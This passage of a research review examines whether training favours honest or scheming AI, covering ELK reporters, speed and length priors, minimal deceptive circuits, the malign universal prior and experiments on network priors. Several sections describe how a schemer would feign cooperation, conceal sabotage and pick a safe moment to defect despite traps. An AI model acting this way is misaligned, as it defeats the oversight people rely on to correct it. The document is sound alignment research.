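An interpreter for the second machine, written for the first, would have to contain the whole 10,000-bit model of people. In the case of schemers, a machine containing that much relevant information would look rigged. Here it is a natural choice, because Christiano and colleagues train the reporter as an extra output of a system that already predicts what will happen in a room with people. To measure only the reporter's length is to treat that system as part of the reference machine.

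### Penalising length

Christiano and colleagues consider whether better training data could avoid the comparison, by letting the person who operates the vault label the scenes. If a camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities, an operator might exploit number 9 while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would get this scene wrong. A reporter that checked all hundred vulnerabilities on the observer's behalf would get it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues find similar gaps when AI assistants help the operator, so they look for a penalty that would make training produce the translator even when both reporters fit the data.

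A penalty on length, the obvious candidate, fails if the AI system's concepts are far enough from human ones. The simulator's length depends on the human model, which stays the same size, but the dictionary grows as the system's concepts get further from ours. A system might represent the world as solid objects, molecules, atoms or fields, and each step to a lower level makes "a person in the room" harder to define. If every step added 2,000 bits to the 4,000-bit dictionary, the fourth would make the translator longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that physics doesn't have endless levels. But the inner workings of existing networks are already complicated enough that a translation could be long.

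Christiano suggested a way round this in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), in which the honest procedure would offset its own length by reducing what else training has to specify. As Hubinger reconstructs it, training first chooses the honest procedure, leaving a gap in the world model where the model of people belongs. It then fills the gap only with models of people whose answers agree with the honest ones. Suppose the honest procedure takes 10,000 bits and the model of people takes 20,000, half of which describe how they use language. If the agreement rule determines that half, training has to specify only the other 10,000 bits. The honest route then takes 20,000 bits in total, the same as specifying the model of people without any honest procedure. This removes the simulator's advantage, but giving the translator an advantage requires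 a further step.

Hubinger found several ways to defeat the scheme. Honest answers should not have to match confused people's answers, so one version of the rule requires agreement only on questions that people understand. A model of people with "rocks for brains", who understand nothing, meets that requirement automatically. The rule then determines nothing about language, and the saving disappears. Hubinger calls this problem "basically fatal" to that version, but suggests that defining a set of basic factual questions without referring to people might help.

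### Penalising computing time

A penalty on computing time might favour honesty, because the simulator has to work out what a person would infer, whereas the translator can look up conclusions that the AI system has already reached. Looking them up can still take a lot of computation, since even a simple question could involve a great many nodes in a net with 10¹³ of them. But nobody can draw every possible inference from a complicated scene, so a simulator could keep improving its answers by computing for longer, while the translator doesn't have to repeat the inferences the system has already made.

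Penalizing computing time works only if the training questions are hard enough for the extra thinking to matter. If they are easy, the simulator can answer them correctly with a fixed amount of computation, and translation takes more than that once the AI system is large enough. Very hard questions may not help either, because both the simulator and the translator could fail to decode an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues still regard computing time as much more promising than length, since a well-designed set of questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

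Hubinger is more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A *speed prior* favours programs that run quickly, and if only speed counts, the fastest program may be a table that stores the training answers. His example is a box of bouncing balls that mostly collide with their neighbours during training. With 1,000 balls, there are 499,500 pairs that could collide. If each ball has six neighbours, a program that checks only neighbouring pairs makes 3,000 checks, so it is much faster and does equally well in training, but it fails as soon as the balls mix. A short program would probably have applied one general rule to every pair.

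A usable speed prior therefore has to penalise length as well, and someone must choose how many bits a given amount of time counts for. For example, the translator might take 12,000 bits and a million steps, while the simulator takes 10,000 bits and five million steps.

| Charge for time | Translator's total | Simulator's total | Favoured reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per 1,000 steps | 13,000 | 15,000 | Translator |
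| 1 bit per 10,000 steps | 12,100 | 10,500 | Simulator |
| 1 bit per doubling of the steps | about 12,020 | about 10,022 | Simulator |

The prior favors the translator only if it penalizes each step by more than 1/2000 of a bit. We can't tell from the description of the two reporters whether that penalty is right.

Computation time also depends on the machine, and the invariance theorem doesn't limit how much, because it concerns only program length. Hubinger notes that the brain has plenty of memory but performs consecutive steps slowly, so it favours stored answers over long calculations much more than a computer does. A commenter on his essay pointed out that looking up an answer takes time too. In a circuit, finding an entry in a table takes more layers of logic as the table grows, while checking whether a number is odd only requires reading its last binary digit. If signals also need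 time to travel along wires, large tables become slower still.

There is some evidence that strong selection for speed would make networks less capable. In a pattern called *double descent*, as developers enlarge a network, its errors on new data may fall, rise to a peak when the network is just large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. Hubinger observes that the smallest network that fits the data would be at this peak. A commenter replied that these experiments vary the width of a network, and that networks with the same number of layers run at about the same speed. Hubinger also notes that a penalty on the number of layers looks less damaging, because developers can trade depth against width over a large range without losing performance.

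### Counting logic gates

Counting logic gates is one way to avoid choosing how much weight to give running time relative to description length. A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free network of gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. Each gate adds to the circuit's description and performs one operation when the circuit runs, so the number of gates measures both length and computation. Hubinger considers circuit size the best of the speed-like measures for this reason, but he knows of no argument that it balances the two in a way that favours honesty.

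In 2022 Hubinger and a colleague tried to improve the odds by also considering how much of the AI system each reporter depends on. The translator is useless without the particular system whose concepts it translates, while the simulator needs only the system's model of people. Let M be the whole system, H the part that models people and c the number of gates. By adding a term that favours dependence on M, they reduced the condition for honesty to win from c(f⁺) < c(f⁻) to

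c(f⁺) < c(f⁻) + c(M − H)

where M − H is everything in the system apart from its model of people. If M − H has a million gates, the translator can be nearly a million gates larger than the simulator and still win. It can still lose if its dictionary is much larger than the system it translates, and the analysis doesn't rule this out.

### Can the smallest circuit deceive?

Circuit size had already come up in discussions of deception. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves them. He suspected that it could not. If a daemon uses complicated reasoning to decide whether to make good predictions, one could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes". The resulting circuit would be smaller and would always try to predict well. This is hard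 to prove because the reasoning and the prediction might be too entangled for any efficient method to separate.

Hubinger gave a conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). The argument starts with a very large collection of tasks, such as classifying images according to whatever examples come with them. Storing every solution would take too many gates, so the smallest circuit might be one that learns, by searching for a good model for each task and then running it. The search has to use few gates, but the models it finds don't have to be small. If such a search tends to find simple models, and the simple model it finds for some task is deceptive, then the smallest circuit for the whole collection will deceive on that task. Hubinger then combines the collection into one large task to which the same conclusion applies.

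One commenter doubted that the best circuit would search at all, since people use machine learning when they don't know how to write the solution directly, and the smallest circuit could contain good shortcuts instead. Hubinger replied that some families of problems are too large for stored answers. For example, a method that moves downhill step by step is hard to beat for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception. It would work for any other behaviour, and it shows only that a bad result for a collection of tasks implies a bad result for one task. Whether minimal circuits deceive therefore depends on Hubinger's assumptions about what a small search procedure would find.

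In his 2024 exchange with Belrose, Hubinger wrote that he had once thought a prior favoring small circuits might rule out deceptive alignment, but no longer did. Finding any reasonable prior that would rule it out seemed out of reach to him, and he expected more from experiments.

Belrose thought circuit priors were as irrelevant to neural networks as Turing machines are. Training adjusts the numbers in a circuit whose structure, size and running time are already fixed, so it never compares a short circuit with a long one. Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size, but Belrose was not persuaded. When a network's running time is fixed, a speed penalty can matter only indirectly, for example if unnecessary reasoning uses up steps that could have gone towards earning reward.

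### The extra reasoning a schemer must do

Carlsmith estimates how much extra reasoning a schemer has to do. It has to work out why to cooperate and when to stop, and to conceal any sabotage of its developers' work in the meantime. He thinks deciding to cooperate may be easy, but choosing a safe moment to stop could be hard when people are constantly setting traps. He compares this to planning a coup in a police state where the police control much of what the plotter sees.

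To assess just the decision to cooperate, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 consecutive steps on each input. If the schemer needs ten of those steps before it starts working for reward, it loses about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith's generous upper limit on the saving from a simpler goal is a millionth of the network's parameters, or 0.0001%. The saving would outweigh the loss only if a given share of the parameters mattered more than a thousand times as much as the same share of the computation. With the 50-parameter saving for pointers in a trillion-parameter network, the required ratio rises to twenty million.

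Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. But storing it would take up parameters, and training might then keep the stored conclusion and discard the goal that led to it. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts a network more than a simpler goal helps it, but that either effect could be negligible compared with ordinary choices such as when to stop training. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) supports the same view more firmly, and disagrees with Hubinger about how much weight to give a speed prior.

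### Is telling the truth the easiest way to earn reward?

A related argument for honesty is that lies are hard to keep consistent. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder investigation, in which an innocent person only has to remember what happened that night, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it free of contradictions. If training rewards answers that pass enough checks, telling the truth might be the easiest way to earn the reward.

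Christiano and colleagues explore a version of this in which people compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. Two scenes might be almost identical except that the tampering is obvious in only one. A simulator would report tampering in that scene and not in the other, which would look suspicious. If the checks used scenes chosen at random, a dishonest reporter might have to consider a vast number of other possible scenes before answering, and honesty could become the policy that takes the least computing time.

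But a reporter can be consistent without being honest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describe one that uses the AI system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose a possible world that fits what people can see, then answers questions about that world instead of the real one. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this variant is too. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. The effort this strategy takes depends mainly on how well people can check the answers and doesn't have to grow with the AI system, so with a complicated enough system it could take less effort than translation. They describe this argument as "very far from watertight", and think that some form of checking might still give honesty a large advantage.

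Carlsmith accepts that deception often succeeds among people, and that it can be easy for someone far more capable than the audience, such as an adult playing a bluffing game with children. The comparison with a murder investigation also assumes that the truth is easy to put into words. An innocent suspect remembers the evening in the same terms the detective uses, so he has nothing to translate. An AI system that represents the room as trillions of points would first need a dictionary to translate them into human terms, and telling the truth is easier only if that dictionary is simpler than a convincing story.

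## Is the universal prior itself hostile, and does that carry over to trained networks?

In 2016 Christiano argued that relying on the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, could be dangerous. Some of the short programs that predict our observations may simulate worlds with intelligent agents in them. These agents could make accurate predictions until a false one served their purposes. A prior with this property is called *malign*. Mark Xu set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument is based only on program length, not on how gradient descent works.

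### Agents inside a short program

Xu's example is predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room they are in. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the keyboard. The second program needs far more computation, but the Solomonoff prior weights programs only by length, and the second may be shorter because the early universe may be easier to describe than a furnished room. A third program simulates a different universe, in which somebody is simulating ours, and outputs what the person types in that simulation.

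Indirect programs like the third are sometimes the shortest. For example, Xu invents a version of Python that ignores any letter outside quotation marks unless it appears ten times in a row. A long program written this way would be nearly ten times longer. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest programs in the new language spell out exec in forty letters and then quote ordinary Python. If the new language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacked, nearly all of the shortest programs would bypass it.

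A very short program can also simulate a world with simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. If such a world is large enough and runs for long enough, intelligent life may evolve and gain control of much of it. To make predictions, the program has to turn events in this world into a string of digits, for example by reading one cell at regular intervals.

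The inhabitants may discover that their laws are simple and realise that a program simulating their world has considerable weight in a simplicity prior. If people in another universe use such a prior to make an important decision, whoever controls the right cell can influence them. The inhabitants first work out what those people have observed so far and write it into the cell, so that their program fits the data. When the decision comes, they write a false prediction that leads those people to, for example, build a machine that serves the inhabitants' goals.

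### What the agents need, in bits

The honest program needs K(P) bits to describe our physics and L bits to point to the sensor whose readings we want to predict. The agents' program needs K(A) bits to describe their world and c bits to say where to read the output. If only some civilisations would attempt the manipulation, the agents' program also loses weight equivalent to d extra bits. If one in a thousand would, d is about 10.

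The agents also have to choose which sensor's readings to imitate. If they picked at random, giving simpler targets more weight, our sensor would come up with a probability of about 2^(−K(P)−L), which costs them as many bits as the whole honest program. But they can ignore all data that nobody uses to make an important decision. If this saves s bits, their program's effective length is

K(A) + c + d + K(P) + L − s

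and it outweighs the honest program when

s > K(A) + c + d

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth makes nearly the same comparison between the length of the agents' physics and the length of a pointer to us. The Solomonoff prior isn't restricted to data from a sensor that somebody is using. The data could equally come from the inside of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify a sensor on a robot. The agents don't need those bits because they have no reason to influence a star.

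This saving has a limit. If an instruction of e bits can pick out the places where somebody uses a simplicity prior to make an important decision, the honest program could include that instruction and save the same s bits, so s can't be larger than e. The agents therefore win only if describing a whole world that produces them takes fewer bits than describing such decision-makers directly. Christiano thinks it probably does, because simple laws can produce intelligence without a description of it, whereas defining a prior inside itself takes a lot of code. Wyeth isn't sure which description is longer.

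Xu roughly estimates that the rules of the Game of Life might take 4 bytes, a starting pattern 8 and the reading rule 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. Against that total, perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which saves 10 bits. Perhaps one universe in a million, or in a billion, uses a reference machine on which the agents' world has a short description, which saves another 20 to 30 bits.

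These two savings come to at most 40 bits, so at least 88 more would have to come from ignoring stars, dust clouds and everything else that makes no decisions. That is possible, since it takes about 615 bits to single out one of the roughly 10¹⁸⁵ smallest physically meaningful volumes in the observable universe. But the length of the direct instruction e limits the saving, and nobody has worked out that length.

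### Guessing the reference machine

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. Programmers competing to write short code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. The difference between the shortest and the longest is 720 bits, several times the 128 bits that Xu allows for the whole world. Xu uses the shortest version because the agents can concentrate on people whose machines make the agents' world simple.

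The agents therefore need to know which machines people in other universes are likely to use. Carlsmith asks whether the argument assumes that simplicity is objective, since the agents are supposed to realise that their world is likely under the prior. Christiano's version doesn't need that assumption, because his agents simulate the histories of many civilisations and learn which machines those civilisations tend to define. He imagines that perhaps one civilisation in a million uses something equivalent to Turing machines.

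The people who consult the prior can make this harder through their choice of machine. If they build our physics into it, the honest program becomes shorter by nearly K(P) bits, and the agents lose that much of their advantage unless they foresee the choice and concentrate on people who make it. A machine with a short built-in name for "whoever is consulting this machine" would make it harder still. If the name took 20 bits, the agents could save no more than about 20 bits by ignoring everyone else, which is too few to offset a world that takes 128 bits to specify. But a machine can also favor the agents, for example by running their world when given the program "1".

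Xu also considers choosing the machine at random, using precise historical records as the source of randomness. The agents would then have to simulate our history in great detail to find out which machine to target. This works only if such simulations take a lot of computation in every universe and agents in different universes can't coordinate.

### Objections and answers

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then start to lie without the lie being part of the program, because its inhabitants can think of the lie while the program runs. Xu says this in reply to the objection that such a program seems more complicated than one that keeps predicting correctly. Hubinger gave the same answer to the objection that a schemer's plans must make it more complex.

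Wentworth objects that, with enough data, the Solomonoff prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so the agents can't keep their influence. This is true in the long run, but if the manipulative programs that have fitted the data so far have 2³⁰ times the weight of the honest one, the limit on mistakes still allows about 30 false predictions. Even one of these could lead to an irreversible decision. Wyeth expects the danger to fade as time passes without interference, because moments simple enough to single out become rarer, though this could take many years.

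Another objection is that the inhabitants can't see which part of their world the program reads, so they would have to guess where to write. Christiano replied that they could write the same message in many places, for example in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter or in the universe's most energetic events. For illustration, he supposed that one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of reading digits out of a universe records a particular camera on Earth, while one in 2⁶⁰⁰ records something an advanced civilisation can control. If the two universes are equally simple, the inhabitants have up to 400 bits to single out our decision, enough to choose among 10¹²⁰ equally likely targets. However, 600 bits for the output is far more than the 2 bytes (16 bits) in Xu's estimate.

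Xu argues that the influences of agents in different worlds may not cancel out, even though the agents might want different things. One simple world may have most of the influence, because each extra bit needed to describe a world halves its weight. If a hundred worlds were equally simple, the agents in each could attempt the manipulation one time in a hundred to avoid interfering with one another.

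The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The agents live in worlds that a computer can simulate, but no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so they can't simulate anybody who uses it exactly. They could simulate somebody who uses an approximation, but that approximation would have to run a copy of the agents' own world along with many other programs, so the copy would run much more slowly than the original. By the time the agents' simulation showed somebody reading their output, they would have produced it long before. A practical approximation would also favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is extremely slow.

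In the discussion, a commenter replied that the agents could reason about the prior's users without simulating them in full, just as an expert who advises a government can guess how it will weigh rival advice without building a copy of it. Chess programs also find good moves while treating the later stages of a game crudely. nostalgebraist answered that some approximations leave out what determines the result, as when someone calculates the forces on an aeroplane wing but ignores the thin layer of air next to its surface. Both sides thought a formal model would help, but none came out of the discussion. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice".

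### Whether a network could have the same problem

The original argument can't apply directly to a trained network, because the agents' program has to simulate a world through the evolution of life and the whole history of a civilisation before it makes its first useful prediction. The network Carlsmith imagined performs at most 10,000 consecutive steps on each input. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can take many more steps, but still far too few to simulate a universe.

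A limit on running time doesn't by itself make a prior safe, though. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one commenter proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time, which would preserve a bound on total error like Solomonoff's. Another replied that a program with goals of its own could stay within the bound by saving its false predictions for the right moment. The time limit would also exclude an honest simulation of our universe, leaving whatever efficient predictors the search found. One of these could be a schemer even without containing a simulated civilisation.

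Perhaps an AI system could also fall for the manipulation merely by thinking about it. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest and extremely capable system that advises humanity on whether to fight its alien neighbours or give up territory. The system reasons that somebody could simulate millions of moments like this one with few resources, and that it is therefore probably in a simulation. It then guesses that the simulators want humanity to give up territory, concludes that they will make that choice turn out well, and recommends it.

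This doesn't require a simplicity prior, unless the universe is infinite and the system needs some way to weigh infinitely many possibilities. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask only which outcome is probable, because a decision matters far more outside a simulation than inside one. He doubts any of this matters in practice in the near future.

One reviewer of Xu's essay is more worried, and thinks the danger exists for any system, including a neural network, that prefers simple explanations of its observations and is clever enough to reason about other universes. Another reader replied that people don't behave this way, since no argument about distant simulators would persuade most of them to harm their families. The reviewer answered that people do sometimes act against their instincts because they believe gods will reward or punish them. Comparing program lengths can't settle this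 disagreement, because it is about how a system's beliefs affect its actions.

Belrose is willing to accept that the Solomonoff prior is malign and could lead to scheming, but takes this as a reason not to use it as a model of deep learning. Belrose thinks deep learning doesn't approximate the Solomonoff prior in any meaningful sense. Hubinger has written that essentially all of his hope about networks' inductive biases comes from their being unlike a true simplicity prior. Carlsmith gives the argument little weight. In an essay on the universal prior, he lists manipulation by simulated agents among its possible problems but says he hasn't examined it in depth.

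Someone who uses program length to predict schemers, but doesn't expect networks to contain hostile civilisations, needs to explain why the measure works only in the first case. Running time could be the reason, since a schemer's extra reasoning may take only a tiny share of a network's steps, whereas simulating a universe would take vastly more than all of them. The argument for schemers can therefore hold even if the malign prior has no counterpart in real networks. But if running time matters, program length alone doesn't determine what training produces, so a shorter description isn't enough to show that training will favour a schemer.

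## Which functions do neural networks favour before and during training?

Researchers can measure which functions a small network favours without first deciding what counts as simple. They draw its weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this millions of times. The rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights is called the *parameter-function map*. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its *network prior*, written P(f). Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis introduced this approach in 2018 and found that simple functions come up exponentially more often than complicated ones. Training also starts from random weights, so the network prior could help predict what training produces, provided that gradient descent doesn't change the proportions too much.

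### Drawing networks at random

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so listing the output for each in order gives a 128-bit string that completely describes the function. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The main network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute any of them, and the researchers drew its weights from a bell curve 100 million times.

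Some functions came up very often, whereas the same one would almost never come up twice if all were equally likely. Apart from the first few, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r). By this rule, the ten-thousandth most common function should come up about once in 900,000 draws.

To find out whether the common functions were also the simple ones, the experimenters needed a measure of complexity that didn't come from the network. They chose one based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind gzip. It reads a string from left to right and counts how often a new pattern appears. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 contains very few patterns, while a record of coin tosses keeps producing new ones. With this measure standing in for Kolmogorov complexity, the prior fell roughly as

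P(f) ≈ 2^(−K(f))

Each extra bit of complexity therefore halved a function's probability, as it does in the Solomonoff prior.

The number of functions with complexity K, however, grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects nearly cancel, so a random draw is about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity, even though far more functions have high complexity. Hubinger's padded tapes had the same property. For these small networks, counting weight settings gives a result much closer to his count of programs than to Belrose and Pope's count of functions.

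### Weakening the preference for simple functions

A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't prove that the preference for simple functions makes networks generalise, since some other property might be responsible. Earlier researchers had trouble testing this because they couldn't change the preference very much. Mingard and colleagues found a way to change it more by varying σ_w, the spread of the initial weights, in networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. A small σ_w puts the network in an *ordered* regime, where similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer, while a large σ_w makes it *chaotic*, so that small differences between inputs grow until the outputs are nearly unrelated.

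With σ_w = 1, the prior followed 2^(−K). With σ_w = 8, the preference for simple functions was weaker, though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Even this preference was too weak to offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity. For example, if the prior fell as 2^(−0.8K), a function of complexity 20 would be 2⁶⁴ times as likely as one of complexity 100. But there are 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they would be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely.

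The experimenters then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half the test inputs wrong on average. The network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than the network with σ_w = 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complicated ones. Across 1,000 training runs for each target, the first network's most common answer was typically simpler than the target, while the second's was typically more complicated. In a separate test with 100 training inputs, the experimenters took 10,000 samples from each network. The first network's solutions all had complexities below about 70, and the second's were all above that.

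A simple calculation predicted most of these results without any training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m randomly chosen examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has roughly a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior over complexity predicted how complex the trained functions would be, and the predictions matched the trained networks well for several targets and training set sizes.

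The same pattern appeared with photographs and handwritten digits. Widening the spread of the initial weights or adding layers pushed tanh networks further into the chaotic regime, and their errors on new images increased. This evidence is less direct because these systems were too large for the full calculation. The result for seven inputs comes from a true experiment, in which the researchers weakened the preference for simplicity while keeping the architecture the same. Generalisation suffered on the targets where that preference should help.

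### A bound that holds for almost any distribution

There is a theoretical reason to expect complicated functions to be rare, which goes back to work by Leonid Levin in the 1970s. Suppose that random weights produce a function f with probability P(f). A Shannon–Fano code for the distribution can then name f in about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A program that contains a description of the network, the rule for drawing weights and this codeword can print f. If the description and the rule take c bits, then

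K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c

and therefore

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

For networks, researchers use a version that replaces K with a computable measure and the exponent with −aK(f) + b, where a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

However, the argument uses almost nothing about neural networks. It works for any distribution with a short description, including one that gives all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven inputs the same probability. None of these functions needs much more than 128 bits to describe, so a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ satisfies the bound, up to its constant factor. The bound therefore limits how common complicated functions can be without showing that simple ones are common. The lecture slides *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) include a draft page that acknowledges this limitation and adds that in very chaotic networks the prior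 approaches a uniform distribution.

The experiments provide evidence that the bound cannot provide. The measured probabilities of simple functions could have been far below the bound, as they are at σ_w = 8, but at σ_w = 1 they came close to it. The experiments also avoid what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, because the Lempel-Ziv measure does not depend on the network.

Sterkenburg accepts that this result is interesting but objects to calling the Lempel-Ziv measure a proxy for *the* universal notion of simplicity. In his view, the finding is that certain networks behave as though their prior came from one popular type of compression algorithm. That leaves open which kinds of data the preference suits, a question Solomonoff's theory doesn't help to answer. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which partly answers the objection by suggesting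 that the finding doesn't depend on one compressor.

A function's measured complexity depends on how one writes the function down. If the 128 possible input combinations are listed in numerical order, the function that returns its first input is a string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. If we shuffle the list, the same function looks like a series of coin tosses, and a Lempel-Ziv compressor can barely compress it. Anyone who knows the shuffle can undo it, but describing the shuffle takes hundreds of bits. Numerical order is a reasonable choice for seven binary inputs, but there is no equally obvious way to list the situations a language model might encounter.

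### Sensitivity, frequency and the effect of architecture

Other measures of which functions networks favour don't require a compressor. One is *sensitivity*, the chance that changing a single input changes the output. Louis's slides report that randomly weighted networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, compute functions with much lower average sensitivity than randomly chosen functions. Another measure is balance, or how evenly a function's answers split between yes and no. If a perceptron, the simplest one-layer network, has random weights and no constant term, the number of possible inputs to which it answers yes is equally likely to take any value. Few functions answer yes to almost everything or almost nothing, so each of those lopsided functions gets a large share of the probability. In very wide ReLU networks, the bias towards lopsided functions grows with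 every added layer.

A related idea is *frequency*, or how quickly a function's output alternates as its inputs change. Researchers have connected good generalisation with functions of low frequency, which is close to what Belrose had in mind when citing networks' bias towards smooth functions. For networks that can change only their last layer, one can calculate the order in which training picks up different patterns. The rest of such a network determines a set of basic patterns, each with a number ρ called its eigenvalue. After training for a time t at learning rate η, the network has learned a fraction

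1 − e^(−ηρt)

of each pattern. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 1 and another has 0.01, the network will have learned only about 4.5% of the second by the time it has learned 99% of the first. Training that stops at this point favours the first pattern heavily, whichever of them has the shorter program.

These preferences overlap, since a constant function has low sensitivity, low frequency and a very short program, but they aren't the same. A function whose output rarely changes when one input changes is simple in most languages, but many functions with short programs are extremely sensitive.

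A network's size is a poor guide to the complexity of what it learns. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. This result is compatible with a preference for functions that *use* few parameters, but not with a preference for small networks.

Architecture and activation function both affect which functions a network favours. ReLU networks keep nearly the same preference for simplicity whatever the spread of their initial weights, whereas tanh networks can lose much of it. In one experiment, *max-pooling*, a step in some image networks that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, made the most accurate function more probable both before and after training. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*,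 compares priors across a wider range of designs, including convolutional image networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models. In all of them, a function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. But when the thesis compares the rankings of three image classifiers, different architectures rank the functions differently.

The thesis also proves that the Solomonoff prior approaches the same inverse relation on every reference machine, so we can't use the relation to tell which language a network's preferences resemble. Nor does the relation guarantee that the preferences are useful. Mingard describes a prior that follows it while ignoring the structure of the inputs entirely, and calls this a bad prior. The order of the ranking determines which of two solutions is favoured, but the result for transformers concerns only how steeply the probabilities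 fall.

### Does training follow the network prior?

Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random until some of them fit the data. In principle it could favour quite different functions from those that random drawing favours. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing the two procedures. If we draw weights at random and keep only the networks that fit a training set S perfectly, the probability of ending up with a fitting function f is

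P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The B stands for Bayesian, because this is the result of updating the network prior on the data. Dividing by P(S) leaves the odds between any two fitting functions unchanged. The corresponding probability for gradient descent, P_SGD(f | S), is the share of training runs that end at f when each run starts from fresh random weights. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples.)

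The main experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into odd and even. The experimenters trained the network a million times on 10,000 pictures and identified each resulting function by its answers on 100 others. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, about 10³⁰. They wanted to compare the trained networks with random weights that also fit the 10,000 pictures, but drawing weights at random until some fit was infeasible. Instead, they relied on the fact that the outputs of an extremely wide network with random weights follow a bell curve in many dimensions. They adjusted this curve to the training labels and sampled from it directly.

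The two procedures found largely the same functions. A few dozen of the 10³⁰ possible functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases, and each one's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both procedures found made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Only about one in 10²⁵ possible functions makes three errors or fewer, yet both procedures averaged fewer than two errors per hundred pictures. Similar comparisons with clothing pictures, film reviews and several variants of gradient descent also showed strong correlations.

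One explanation is that each function occupies a region of the space of weights. The chance of drawing a function at random is proportional to the size of its region, while the chance of reaching it by training is proportional to the size of its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which gradient descent ends up there. If some regions are many trillions of times larger than others, they are likely to have much larger basins too. Mingard and colleagues compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that random sequences produce most often are also the ones evolution tends to reach first. The argument depends on very large differences in size, because details of the training procedure can decide the outcome when the regions are similar.

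The experimenters saw this when they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that fit such data are complicated, and the prior distinguishes between them much less sharply. Training still found nearly all the functions that random sampling favoured, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions the sampling never produced. The table compares average errors on new data, with a further case from Mingard's thesis in the last row.

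| Task and network | Random sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ReLU network | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| Ionosphere measurements, three hidden layers | 5.41% | 4.59% |
| Handwritten digits, 20% random labels | 5.80% | 13.4% |
| Handwritten digits, chaotic tanh network (σ_w = 5) | 41% | About 10% |

In the last case, training did much better than random sampling. Mingard explains that a single sample from a chaotic network is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many samples. The trained network behaved like that average. So even when the prior contains the right answer, a typical draw from it may poorly predict what training finds.

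Training settings such as batch size and step size also matter. With one variant of gradient descent, increasing the batch from 32 pictures to 512 raised the average error on the digits from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making the steps four times larger then reduced it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. That is fair when explaining why networks generalise at all, but the effects might not be second-order when forecasting which of two solutions training will produce when the prior barely favours one.

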